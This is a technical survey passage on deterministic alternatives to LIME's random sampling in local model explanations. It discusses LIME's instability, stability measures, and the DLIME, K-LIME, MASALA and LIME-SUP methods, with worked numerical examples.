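# Deterministic alternatives to random sampling in local model explanations

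## How LIME explains a prediction, and what its random sampling costs

A local explanation explains why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. It describes how the output behaves near that input, in terms simple enough for a person to read, and leaves out the rest of the model, which may be a forest of a thousand decision trees or a neural network with millions of parameters. The model being explained is called the *black-box model*, since the explainer can send it inputs and read its outputs but doesn't need access to its internals. The input whose prediction is being explained is called the *target instance*.

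LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, is one of the most widely used methods of this kind. More than 21,000 papers had cited theirs by January 2025, according to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025). LIME draws random points around the target instance, collects the black-box model's output at each, and fits a simple model to the results. Because the points are random, two runs on the same input can identify different features as important, so a loan applicant who asks twice why a bank's model turned her down may get two different reasons.

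### From an input to a set of coefficients

LIME first represents the target instance x using features that a person can understand. For a text, these are its words, each present or absent. For an image, they are *superpixels*, connected patches of similar pixels that LIME switches on or off as a unit. The explanation uses only these features, even if the black-box model works on word embeddings or raw pixel values. The target instance becomes x′, a vector of ones, because all of its words or patches are present.

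LIME then creates *perturbations*, altered copies of the target instance. It randomly chooses how many of the instance's 1s to keep, then which ones, and sets the rest to 0. Each resulting binary vector z′ corresponds to a real input z, which is the text without the missing words or the picture with the missing patches greyed out. LIME sends z to the black-box model f and records f(z), typically the probability of the class being explained. The perturbations form the *neighbourhood*, the set of points on which the explanation is based.

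Points far from the target instance should count for less, so LIME gives each one the weight

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / w²).

D is a distance, and w is the *kernel width*, the setting that decides how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. The last step is to fit the *surrogate*, a simple model g that stands in for f near x. LIME chooses the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the perturbations and Ω penalises complexity. In the original algorithm g is linear and Ω forbids more than K non-zero coefficients. Exact minimisation under that limit is intractable, so LIME picks K features with the Lasso (a regression whose penalty drives many coefficients to exactly zero) and then fits those K by weighted least squares.

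LIME presents the coefficients as its explanation of the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues show that these coefficients can reveal a problem that accuracy alone would hide. Their example is a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject.

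LIME's public code uses a different default procedure for numerical tables, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The code divides each feature's range into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To create each perturbed sample, it picks a random bin for every feature and draws a value within that bin from a truncated normal distribution. The black-box model receives these values, but the surrogate receives only a 1 for each feature whose value is in the same bin as the target instance's, and a 0 for each other feature. An explanation therefore has the form "feature 3 lies between 1.5 and 7.8, and this raised the prediction".

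The weights depend on the same ones and zeros. If a perturbation falls outside the target's bin on m of the d features, its weight is exp(−m / (2w²)), with a factor of 2 that the original formula lacks. The LIME package's documentation gives a default w of 0.75·√d, which makes the weight exp(−m / (1.125·d)). Sokol and Flach (2020) observe in *Explainability Fact Sheets* that binning before sampling makes LIME's points look more like a global sample than a local one, and that the distance weights counterbalance this. At the default width they do not counterbalance it much, because a perturbation outside the target's bin on every feature still carries 41% of the target instance's weight.

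Despite these problems, LIME can find the features a model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any instance, so they knew in advance which features it should find. With 15,000 perturbations per explanation, LIME recovered more than 90% of them. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for a linear black-box model, LIME's large-sample coefficients are proportional to the model's own and are zero for features the model doesn't use.

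### Where the variation comes from

Ribeiro and colleagues considered their method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant points carry little weight. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*. They generated data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide it into six regions, in each of which only three features determined the label. They then trained a random forest, ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region, and recorded which three features it selected each time.

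LIME's selections changed from run to run because of the random draw. In several regions, the features it selected most often were also wrong. It tended to select the features that the tree had used to divide the data and miss the ones that decided the label locally. More runs at the same settings would not have corrected this. When Zhang and colleagues cut the sampling scale to a tenth of its default for a point in one of these regions, LIME selected the right three features.

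LIME's settings also make explanations vary, and can distort them more than the random draw does. Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, explains a random forest that has learned a wave-shaped curve. At a kernel width of 0.08, the surrogate has a slope of −4.5, which matches the curve at the chosen point. At a width of 2, the average slope is 0.64, so the explanation has changed sign. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, show mathematically that changing the kernel width alone can make the coefficient of an important feature vanish. Image explanations also depend on the colour that replaces a missing superpixel. *GLIME* (2023) tried six options, including black, white and the patch's own average colour, and reports that the resulting lists of top features overlapped by less than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with more than 2,000 samples. *Regional Explanations* (2026)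 still counts the kernel width among LIME's weak points, along with a sampling distribution that ignores how features depend on one another.

The stability of LIME's explanations also depends on the black-box model. In *LIME and Sampling*, Gruber explained ten points from a housing-price dataset ten times each and measured the spread of the coefficients. Smoother random forests, with more trees and larger leaves, gave steadier explanations. With boosted trees, the spread grew as long as extra trees lowered the training error, then levelled off. Using linear regression as the black-box model gave very steady coefficients. Zhang and colleagues found that results also differed between inputs. With the same classifier, LIME selected the same sensible words for one document in every run, but uninformative words for another. On a random forest that imitated COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk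 of reoffending, LIME consistently selected the same five features over 50 runs, including race and age. Instability is therefore common but far from universal, and a user who runs LIME only once cannot tell whether its explanation is stable.

These sources interact. A narrow kernel gives few points any real weight, so the explanation depends more on which points are drawn. A wide kernel steadies the coefficients, but it does so by averaging over regions where the black-box model behaves differently. Kopper looked for a width between the two on a bicycle-rental dataset, but for many of the days in it, the explanations were either noisy or global. This seems to be the best practical argument for removing random sampling, because sampling noise pushes users toward wide neighbourhoods, where the explanations are stable but no longer local.

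### Repeatability, robustness and the random seed

In this literature, "stability" refers to at least two properties. *Repeatability* is whether the same input, model and settings give the same explanation on every run. *Robustness* is whether slightly different inputs receive similar explanations. Sokol and Flach call the first "stable" and the second "consistent", and they extend "consistent" to explanations of retrained models. Knab and colleagues group both as one "stability issue". *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) uses "robustness" for changes to the input, the model or the settings, and calls LIME unstable by design because each call generates new points. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure robustness as the largest change in the explanation, relative to the change in the input, within a small region around the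 target instance. A perfectly repeatable method can still do badly on this measure.

In the large-sample limit, random sampling no longer affects the explanations that default tabular LIME produces. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the explanation then depends only on which bins the target instance falls into. Inputs in the same bins therefore receive identical explanations, while two inputs on either side of a bin boundary can receive completely different ones, however close they are.

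Without bins, LIME's coefficients change more smoothly as the input moves. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) study a simplified LIME that draws its points from a normal distribution centred on the target instance, with standard deviation σ on every feature, and fits ordinary least squares with no weights or penalty. They prove that if the black-box model's gradient never exceeds G, moving the input by a distance δ changes the large-sample coefficients by at most Gδ/(2σ). A larger σ therefore makes the explanation more robust. That may not be desirable, because an explanation that stays the same while the model changes sharply is wrong.

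Repeatability alone is easy to get. The LIME package accepts a fixed random seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random generator, so every run can reuse the same points without extra computation. For images, the user must also fix the seed of the algorithm that divides the image into superpixels. Sokol and Flach mention fixing the seed alongside deterministic sampling, apparently treating either as sufficient.

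But there is no reason to prefer the points from one seed over those from another. Gruber explains a sine-shaped model twice, with identical settings and different seeds, and gets two entirely different lines. Fixing the seed would make either line repeatable, but it would still be only one of a wide range of possible explanations. The user would also no longer see the answer change on a second run, which was the only sign of that range. A company that wanted an explanation without "race" in it could abuse this by trying seeds until it got one. Sokol and Flach set a better standard when they write that explanations would ideally differ imperceptibly from sample to sample.

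The same objection applies to deterministic rules. A rule that always picks the same points is as arbitrary as a random seed unless there is a reason to pick those points.

### The measures

*Local fidelity* is how closely the surrogate reproduces the black-box model near the target instance. Its usual measure is the *local R²*,

R² = 1 − Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ π(z)(f(z) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the weighted mean of the outputs. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than a constant. The LIME package returns this score with every explanation. It comes from the same points that produced the fit, and it says nothing about whether the neighbourhood was a sensible one. Kopper warns that at very small kernel widths many different surrogates fit extremely well, because "local" has shrunk to a single observation. Sokol and Flach would rather see the squared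 error in several places: around the target instance, around the nearest decision boundary, and over the whole dataset.

The most common measure of repeatability is the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of features that both of two runs select divided by the number that at least one of them selects. Two runs that each select three features and agree on two of them score 2/4, or 0.5. *DLIME* (2019) reports the *Jaccard distance*, which is one minus the index, over ten runs. *S-LIME* (2021) averages the index over all pairs of 20 runs, separately for the top one to five features. The index doesn't depend on the order of the features, so two runs that rank the same two features in opposite orders still score 1. It also doesn't depend on the sign or size of the coefficients.

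*Rank correlation* measures how closely repeated runs agree on the order of the features. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) computes Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings, between the coefficients of every pair of runs and averages the results. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses Kendall's W, which measures the agreement among many rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, and finds a mean of 0.889 for ordinary LIME on photographs.

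Any method without random sampling gets a perfect score on all of these repeatability measures by construction. We can therefore use them to detect a problem with LIME, but not to determine whether one deterministic method is better than another or whether any of them is right.

The *query count* is the number of calls to the black-box model for one explanation. The LIME package defaults to 5,000 for a row of tabular data and 1,000 for an image. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that 5,000 queries to a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image classifier, took around ten minutes. Hardware has changed since then, which is a reason to count queries rather than seconds. Averaging ten runs to reduce the noise multiplies the query count by ten.

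### A small function with exact answers

Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3·[x₂ > 1],

where the bracket equals 1 if x₂ exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. The target instance is (1, 0.9), where f equals 1. Just past x₂ = 1, a tenth of a unit away, f jumps to 4.

Agarwal and colleagues show that, in their simplified version of LIME, the slope for feature i tends to cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ² as the number of samples grows, where a is a random draw from the neighbourhood. (For a function without jumps, this is also the average gradient over the neighbourhood.) We can compute this limit exactly for our function. If we write the first coordinate as a₁ = 1 + σZ, with Z a standard normal variable, then a₁² = 1 + 2σZ + σ²Z². Since Z² has no covariance with Z, the covariance of a₁² with a₁ is 2σ², and the slope is 2 for every σ. The second coordinate crosses the step when its own standard normal variable exceeds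 0.1/σ. Its covariance with the output is 3σ·φ(0.1/σ), where φ is the standard normal density, so its slope is 3φ(0.1/σ)/σ.

| σ | Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ | Local R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.35 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 7.26 | 0.46 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.0002 | 0.998 |

Even without sampling noise, the explanations differ across values of σ. At σ = 0.5, the two features matter about equally. At σ = 0.1, which is exactly the distance to the step, the slope for x₂ peaks at more than three times the slope for x₁. At σ = 0.02, x₂ does not matter at all. Each surrogate is the best straight-line fit to f over its own neighbourhood, so none of them is wrong; they describe f at different scales. The local R² does not help to choose between them. It is nearly perfect at σ = 0.02, where the explanation omits that an 11% increase in x₂ would quadruple the output, and lowest at σ = 0.1, where the explanation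 gives the step the most weight.

At σ = 0.1, sampling noise affects the slope for x₂ much less than a change of scale does, even with 100 draws. The slope's standard deviation across runs is about 0.15 with 5,000 draws and about 1 with 100. Two seeds with 100 draws each could easily return slopes of 6.3 and 8.3.

The example also shows that a repeatable explanation isn't necessarily robust. The exact slopes for x₂ are perfectly repeatable, but at σ = 0.1 the slope falls from 7.26 to 1.62 when the target instance moves from (1, 0.9) to (1, 0.8). At σ = 0.5, the same move lowers it only from 2.35 to 2.21.

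### Ways to remove the draw

A local explanation method can avoid random sampling in several ways. It can fit its surrogate to real training points from the cluster nearest the target instance, or define its region using a decision tree leaf or a systematic search. It can also replace sampled points with the terms of a Taylor series, go through the regions of an image in a fixed order, or use perturbations chosen in advance by experimental design. If the features are few and binary, it can query every combination. The literature has no settled name for these methods, so here *deterministic local expansion* means any rule that fixes the points, region or series terms of a local explanation without a random draw.

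## Clusters of training data in place of random points (DLIME)

An explainer can avoid random perturbations by fitting its surrogate to the training data, which anyone who trained the model already has. Zafar and Khan built DLIME (Deterministic LIME) on this idea. They had medical diagnosis in mind and feared that doctors would lose trust in a system whose explanations changed from one run to the next.

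The idea had a commercial precursor in K-LIME, an explanation tool in a machine-learning platform, which Hall, Gill and colleagues (2017) describe in *Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI*. K-LIME uses the k-means algorithm to group the training data around K centres. In each cluster, it fits a generalised linear model (a family that includes linear and logistic regression) to the black-box model's predictions. For clusters with fewer than 20 members, it uses a global surrogate fitted to all the training data. K-LIME chooses K to maximise R² across the local surrogates. The 2017 formula for that R² uses the true labels. The formula in the June 2026 edition uses the black-box model's predictions, which is the right comparison for a surrogate.

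K-LIME removes the perturbations but keeps some randomness. Zafar and Khan point out in *Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability* (2021) that k-means by default starts from randomly chosen centres, so two runs can produce different clusters.

### From a dendrogram to a set of coefficients

DLIME uses agglomerative hierarchical clustering instead. The algorithm starts with every training row as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. A *dendrogram* is a tree diagram that shows each merge at a height equal to the distance between the two merged clusters. DLIME cuts the dendrogram at the largest gap between successive merge heights. If the merge heights for N rows are h₁ ≤ h₂ ≤ … ≤ h_{N−1} and the largest gap is between hᵢ and hᵢ₊₁, the cut leaves N − i clusters.

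The target instance was not included in the clustering, so DLIME assigns it to the cluster of its nearest training row. The algorithm allows a vote among the k nearest rows, but Zafar and Khan used k = 1 because larger values made no difference. DLIME then fits a linear regression to all the rows in that cluster and presents the coefficients as the explanation.

We can apply these steps to the function from the previous section, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3·[x₂ > 1], with the target instance (1, 0.9). Suppose the training data has 24 rows, one for each combination of x₁ = 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 or 10 and x₂ = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 or 1.6. If we measure the distance between two clusters by their closest members, the first 18 merges happen at a height of 0.4, the next four at 1, and the last at 6. The largest gap is between 1 and 6, so DLIME cuts there and gets two clusters of 12 rows. The row nearest to the target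 is (1, 0.8), which belongs to the cluster with small x₁. An ordinary regression on f over that cluster's 12 rows gives a slope of 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, with an R² of 0.87.

The other cluster gives slopes of 18 and 3. This version of DLIME can give only two explanations for this model, one per cluster, because the regression depends on the cluster and not on where the target instance lies within it. Instances at (0, 0.4) and (2, 1.6) both get a slope of 2 in x₁, although the true slopes there are 0 and 4.

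### What the regression is fitted to

The pseudocode printed in *DLIME* casts doubt on this account. It computes the distance from each row in the cluster to the target instance, stores the distances in a variable called 𝒴, and passes 𝒴 to the regression in place of the black-box model's outputs. The model does not appear in the pseudocode. If DLIME worked this way, its coefficients would describe only the layout of the training data. In our example, they would be 0 for x₁ and 0.12 for x₂ for any f.

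The text of the same paper contradicts its pseudocode. It describes the clustering and nearest-neighbour steps as a way to obtain "a set of samples and corresponding predictions", as in LIME, and the 2021 article repeats this. The notes that Zafar and Khan supply with their code list the scripts and algorithms but not the regression target. DLIME probably fits the regression to the black-box model's predictions for the rows in the cluster, since the text is more believable than the pseudocode.

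The distances may be left over from LIME's weighting step. If DLIME weights its rows, two instances in the same cluster can get different explanations, though the differences would be small with LIME's wide default kernel. But both papers describe a plain regression on all the rows in the cluster, and neither mentions a kernel for DLIME.

### Ten runs on one patient

The 2019 experiment used three medical datasets, on breast cancer, liver disease and hepatitis. For each one, Zafar and Khan trained a random forest and a neural network with two hidden layers of five and two units. They chose one test instance at random and explained it ten times with LIME, at 5,000 perturbations per run, and ten times with DLIME. They computed the average Jaccard distance between the sets of features selected in each run.

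For DLIME, the distance was 0 in all six cases. For LIME, it was 9.43% (breast cancer), 16.46% (hepatitis) and 17.87% (liver) on the random forests, and 57.95%, 39.04% and 55.00% respectively on the neural networks. If each run listed ten features, a distance of 58% would mean that two runs typically shared about six. The higher distances on the neural networks agree with Gruber's finding that LIME's stability depends on the black-box model, although one patient per dataset is weak evidence for it.

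The figures may not describe one patient. The 2021 article reports the same six LIME figures, identical to the second decimal, as averages over every instance in the test sets, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong. The descriptions of the breast cancer data also conflict. *DLIME* describes a version with 699 rows, but the notes on the code refer to the copy included with scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, which has 569.

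DLIME, on the other hand, was certain to score 0 because it is deterministic. With the training data, model and target instance fixed, every run merges the same clusters in the same order, finds the same nearest training row, and gets the same coefficients from least squares. A program that always named the first five columns of the table would also score 0, so the score doesn't measure DLIME's fidelity.

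*DLIME* mentions a harder test, in which researchers measure the stability of feature selection by repeating it on different training sets, generated by cross-validation or by resampling the rows. DLIME would not automatically get a perfect score on this test, because adding or removing a few rows can move the largest gap in the dendrogram and change every cluster. Neither paper reports such a result, which would be more useful than the zeros to a hospital that retrains its model every few months.

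### Trees in place of the regression

In 2021, Zafar and Khan extended the experiments to twelve datasets, six synthetic and six real, and added a variant called DLIME-Tree. This variant finds the cluster the same way but replaces the linear regression with a random forest of ten regression trees, each up to ten levels deep.

Ten such trees are too many to read at a glance, so DLIME-Tree uses a *decision-path decomposition*. Each node of a regression tree has a value, which is the average output of the training rows that reach it. As an instance moves down from the root, the value changes at every split, and the decomposition credits each change to the feature used in that split. The root's value plus all the changes equals the tree's prediction. For a forest, DLIME-Tree averages these contributions over the trees.

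In our example, a single tree on the 12 rows starts from a root value of 3.17. The target instance (1, 0.9) first goes to the side with x₁ below 1.5, where the average is 2, so x₁ gets −1.17. It then goes to the side with x₂ below 1, where the average is 0.5, so x₂ gets −1.5. A last split on x₁ raises the value from 0.5 to 1, so x₁ gets +0.5. The contributions total −0.67 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂, and the prediction is 1, which equals f(1, 0.9).

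The regression slopes of 2 and 3 describe how the output changes when a feature increases, while the contributions of −0.67 and −1.5 describe how much each of this instance's features lowers its prediction relative to the cluster's average. A doctor may well prefer the contributions, because they concern one patient rather than a group.

DLIME-Tree also brings randomness back, because its surrogate is a random forest, which normally draws rows and features at random. Zafar and Khan write that they disabled this behaviour, but elsewhere in the article they describe setting the seed as the way to disable LIME's randomness. If they did the same here, DLIME-Tree is repeatable only in the way that LIME with a fixed seed is, although its random draws affect only the surrogate and not the neighbourhood.

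### The comparison of quality

In the 2021 article, Zafar and Khan also try to measure whether the explanations are right. They train a logistic regression on the training data and treat it as the true model. They score each explanation by the *cosine similarity* between its coefficients and those of the logistic regression, then average the scores over the test set. A similarity of 1 means that the two lists of coefficients are proportional, and 0 means that they are at right angles as vectors.

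Two further variants were tested to find out which parts of DLIME matter. One replaces hierarchical clustering with k-means, with its randomness disabled. The other drops clustering and fits the regression to the 50 training rows nearest the target instance.

| Dataset | LIME | DLIME | k-means | 50 nearest rows | DLIME-Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic I | 0.694 | 0.727 | 0.583 | 0.336 | 0.356 |
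| Synthetic II | 0.602 | 0.616 | 0.850 | 0.056 | 0.147 |
| Synthetic III | 0.998 | 0.774 | 0.822 | 0.569 | 0.682 |
| Synthetic IV | 0.842 | 0.890 | 0.354 | 0.301 | 0.373 |
| Synthetic V | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.390 | 0.416 |
| Synthetic VI | 0.297 | 0.294 | 0.295 | 0.294 | 0.342 |
| Breast cancer | 0.512 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.299 |
| Hepatitis | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Liver | 0.462 | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.407 |
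| Thyroid | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.181 | 0.200 |
| Pen digits | 0.189 | 0.241 | 0.239 | 0.225 | 0.219 |
| Cardiography | 0.209 | 0.129 | 0.112 | 0.118 | 0.131 |

DLIME scores higher than LIME on seven datasets, lower on three and the same on two. Its average over all twelve is 0.47, compared with 0.46 for LIME. Zafar and Khan acknowledge two exceptions to the success of their methods: LIME's near-perfect score on Synthetic III and the k-means variant's clear win on Synthetic II. They suggest that poor neighbourhoods may be the cause. The table shows a third, Cardiography, where LIME scores 0.209 and no version of DLIME scores above 0.131.

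The results do not support the article's claim that hierarchical clustering is better than k-means. The k-means variant does better on five datasets, worse on four and the same on three. On the breast cancer and liver data, hierarchical clusters, k-means clusters and the 50 nearest rows all give the same quality to three decimals, which is odd because the regressions should have used different rows.

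The 50 nearest rows do worse than DLIME on seven datasets and better on only two. Zafar and Khan conclude that clustering is necessary. Whether that follows depends on which model was explained, and the article is unclear about this. LIME and DLIME may have explained the logistic regression itself. Its local slope for feature i is p(1 − p)βᵢ, where p is the predicted probability and βᵢ is the feature's coefficient. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for all features, so the slopes are proportional to the coefficients everywhere. The low scores of the 50 nearest rows would then show a real failure, but on a model so simple that it needs no local explanations. Alternatively, LIME and DLIME may have explained a random forest or a neural network. The reference would then come from a different model, and a correct local explanation need not match it. A more local method would tend to score lower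 because it was more local.

Either way, the reference is a single global set of coefficients, so a method cannot score higher for describing the area around one instance. The scores are also worryingly low. On four of the six real datasets, no method scores above 0.31, which corresponds to an angle of 72 degrees between the explanation and the supposed truth.

The measure suits DLIME-Tree least because it compares contributions with coefficients. In our example, the tree and the regression describe the same function over the same rows, yet the cosine similarity between the tree's contributions (−0.67, −1.5) and the regression's coefficients (2, 3) is −0.99. The signs differ because contributions are measured relative to the cluster's average. The target instance has an x₁² of 1, against an average of 1.67, and it lies below the step in x₂, while half of the rows lie above it. DLIME-Tree's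 low scores on several datasets may come from this mismatch rather than from bad explanations.

A last test on the breast cancer data retrained the classifier on only the features each method had selected. Accuracy was 96.5% with DLIME-Tree's features, 95.6% with DLIME's and 94.7% with LIME's. The article presents this as evidence that DLIME selects relevant features, but the test set has 114 patients, so each drop in accuracy amounts to one more misclassified patient.

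### How local a cluster is

In the 2019 experiments, the largest gap in the dendrogram gave two clusters on every dataset, so a patient's neighbourhood was one of two large groups. Zafar and Khan trained on 80% of the data, or 455 of the 569 rows in the breast cancer dataset, so the larger cluster must have had at least 228 rows. This is a coarse definition of local, and other datasets would probably give similar results. The last merges in a dendrogram usually join the most distant clusters, so the largest gap tends to be near the top, where few clusters are left.

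The split can also be very uneven. *DLIME* allows the distance between clusters to be measured between their closest members or between their means. If it is measured between closest members, a few outliers can remain separate until the final merge. The largest gap then separates the outliers from everyone else, and nearly every patient is explained by a regression on almost the whole dataset.

Clusters that resemble the classes cause a further problem. Zafar and Khan present two clusters for the two-class breast cancer data and three for the three-class thyroid data, and call three the correct choice. But a good classifier gives nearly the same output for most members of one class. If a cluster contains mostly benign tumours, the predictions within it hardly vary, so the surrogate has little to explain. The boundary between benign and malignant, which a patient would want to know about,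 lies between the clusters.

DLIME's underlying problem is that its clusters depend only on the inputs. Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) object in *MASALA* that rows can be close on some features and distant on others, so a cluster may combine rows on which the model behaves differently. This happens in our example, where the cluster around the target instance lies on both sides of the step at x₂ = 1. K-LIME does slightly better because it chooses the number of clusters by how well the surrogates fit. Tree-based partitioning goes further and uses the model's outputs to draw the regions themselves.

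MASALA keeps the clusters but makes them depend on the model. For each feature, it fits a small weighted regression of the model's prediction on that feature around each training row. Two rows count as similar if their regressions have similar parameters, their values of the feature are similar, and a similar number of rows surrounds each. MASALA clusters similar rows into ranges of the feature where the prediction is roughly linear, and merges ranges that contain too few rows. The neighbourhood of a target instance consists of the training rows that share its range on every feature, and the explanation is a linear regression fitted to the model's predictions for those rows.

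Anwar and colleagues tested MASALA on a model of jet-engine lifetimes and a model of air temperature at Heathrow. They report that its explanations were more faithful and more consistent than those of LIME and CHILLI, a version of LIME that draws perturbations from the distribution of the training data near the target instance. They did not include DLIME in the comparison. They call their clustering deterministic, but they describe it as starting from evenly spaced centres in one place and from random centres in another.

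The stricter neighbourhood can also easily contain too few rows, because it requires similarity in every feature. If each of ten independent features has three equally full ranges, only one row in 59,049 shares all ten ranges with the target instance. The engine dataset has fewer than 46,000 rows. Correlation between features makes the real shortage less severe.

### Sparse regions and access to the data

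DLIME can use only the existing training points near an instance, whereas LIME can generate as many as it needs. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, accept that DLIME is stable but warn that it may approximate the model badly in regions with few training points. *S-LIME* raises the same problem and adds that the number of rows affects the quality of the clusters, which Zafar and Khan concede in both of their papers.

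Clusters can be small, as in the hepatitis data. Removing rows with missing values left 80 patients, 64 of them in the training set, so the smaller of two clusters could have had at most 32. A regression on all 20 features would have had barely enough rows to determine its coefficients, and too few to check them.

In our example, the region between x₁ = 2 and x₁ = 8 has no training rows. An instance at (4.9, 0.9) belongs to the left cluster and gets a slope of 2 for x₁, where the true slope is 9.8. An instance at (5.1, 0.9) belongs to the right cluster and gets a slope of 18, where the true slope is 10.2. Both explanations are perfectly repeatable but badly wrong. A change of 0.2 in one feature multiplies the coefficient by nine, which shows how poor DLIME's robustness can be. Unusual patients are the most likely to fall into such gaps, and perhaps their predictions most need explaining.

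*S-LIME* also objects that DLIME needs access to the training data. LIME's tabular version uses only summary statistics from that data, the quartiles and spread of each feature, while DLIME needs the individual rows. The company that trained the model has them, but an outside auditor who can only query the model usually doesn't, and a hospital may not be free to hand over patient records.

With access to the training data, DLIME queries the black-box model once for each training row and reuses those predictions for every later explanation. For the breast cancer data, this means 455 calls in total, whereas LIME makes 5,000 for each patient. The clustering takes more computation as the dataset grows, because a straightforward implementation compares every pair of rows. The pen digits training set, with about 8,800 rows, has some 39 million pairs.

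The best argument for using training data is that it is realistic. Zafar and Khan note that randomly generated points can differ greatly from the data on which the model was trained, which can make the explanation misleading. For example, LIME's tabular version varies each feature independently, so it can create a tumour with a very large perimeter and a very small area. The training data contains nothing like it, so the black-box model's output there is a poor guide to how it behaves on real patients. DLIME avoids this problem because every row it uses describes a real patient.

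But the correlations in real rows also make them harder to learn from. Perimeter and area rise together in real tumours, so a regression on real rows has little information to separate their effects. If the model's output is a curved function of perimeter and doesn't depend on area, a linear surrogate can still attribute part of the effect to area, because including area helps it fit the curve. Perturbations that vary the two independently avoid this confusion, but they require running the model on tumours that cannot exist.

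## Neighbourhoods found by trees and by search (MAPLE, LIME-SUP and BELLA)

LIME-SUP, MAPLE and BELLA fit linear surrogates to real training rows, as DLIME does, but they use the black-box model's outputs to decide which rows count as near. LIME-SUP divides the data with a decision tree. MAPLE weights each row with a random forest. BELLA widens a neighbourhood around the target instance and keeps the width at which a linear regression scores best. Like DLIME, all three methods can work from one prediction per training row.

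### A regression in every leaf (LIME-SUP)

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)*, tried to improve on K-LIME, which fits one regression per k-means cluster. They worked at Wells Fargo, and banking regulation makes it essential to understand a model. Their method grows one tree over the whole training set and fits a linear regression in each *leaf*, the region at the end of a branch. The explanation for a target instance is the regression in its leaf and the splits that lead there.

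The main version, LIME-SUP-R, starts by regressing the model's predictions on the features over all rows. For each feature and each candidate split point, it fits separate regressions to the rows on either side, and it keeps the split with the lowest total squared error. It repeats this inside each new region until the tree reaches a maximum depth, a region has too few rows, or the fit is good enough. It then prunes splits that barely improve the fit on a separate validation set, and refits each leaf with the Lasso to use fewer features. Trying every split is slow, so Hu and colleagues first shortlist features with a statistical test.

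We can run LIME-SUP on the 24 training rows from the previous section, where f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3·[x₂ > 1] and the target instance is (1, 0.9). A single regression on all the rows has a total squared error of 1,040. The best split lies between x₁ = 2 and x₁ = 8 and cuts the error to 16, so LIME-SUP begins with the same two groups as DLIME. Within the left group, the best split is at x₂ = 1, which cuts that group's error from 8.1 to 2.7. The target's leaf has six rows, all below the step, and its regression has a slope of 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, whereas DLIME's slope for x₂ was 3.

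A slope of 0 is correct for tiny changes in x₂ but badly misleading for a change of 0.2. LIME-SUP records the jump in its tree, where the leaf ends at x₂ = 1 and the regression on the other side has an intercept 3 higher. A user who reads only the coefficients will miss the jump.

The other version, LIME-SUP-D, fits an ordinary tree to the model's partial derivatives and uses the average derivatives in each leaf as that leaf's coefficients. A neural network's derivatives can be computed directly. Forests and boosted trees have stepped outputs, so Hu and colleagues train a neural network to imitate them and use its derivatives. The explanation therefore describes the neural network rather than the original model. Exact derivatives can also miss a jump in the model's output. In our example, the derivative for x₂ is 0 at all 24 rows, so LIME-SUP-D would have no basis for splitting at x₂ = 1.

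Hu and colleagues compared both versions with three variants of K-LIME on a simulation and two of the bank's datasets. The black-box model was a gradient boosting machine (a sequence of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it). The table gives the R² between the surrogates and the model on test data.

| Dataset | LIME-SUP-R | LIME-SUP-D | Best K-LIME variant |
|---|---|---|---|
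| Simulation, 50,000 rows | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Loan defaults, 37,000 rows | 0.754 | 0.727 | 0.588 |
| Home lending, 1 million rows | 0.975 | 0.967 | 0.962 |

The simulation put K-LIME at a disadvantage because its six features came from independent normal distributions, which left no clusters to find, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. The loan data is better evidence, and LIME-SUP-R also did clearly better there. The gap nearly vanishes on the home lending data. None of these experiments includes LIME itself or measures robustness.

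The regions are also very large. The home-lending tree has eight leaves for a million mortgages, so a borrower shares an explanation with a large part of the bank's customers. Such broad explanations suit a bank that wants to check a model as a whole, which was the main purpose of the method, but they are less useful to a borrower with an unusual application.

### How stable the tree is

LIME-SUP-R has no random step, so it grows the same tree on every run with the same training rows, predictions and validation set. LIME-SUP-D sometimes needs an imitation network, and training that neural network introduces randomness. Hu and colleagues write that supervised partitioning gave them more stable trees than clustering, but they report this from experience rather than as a measurement.

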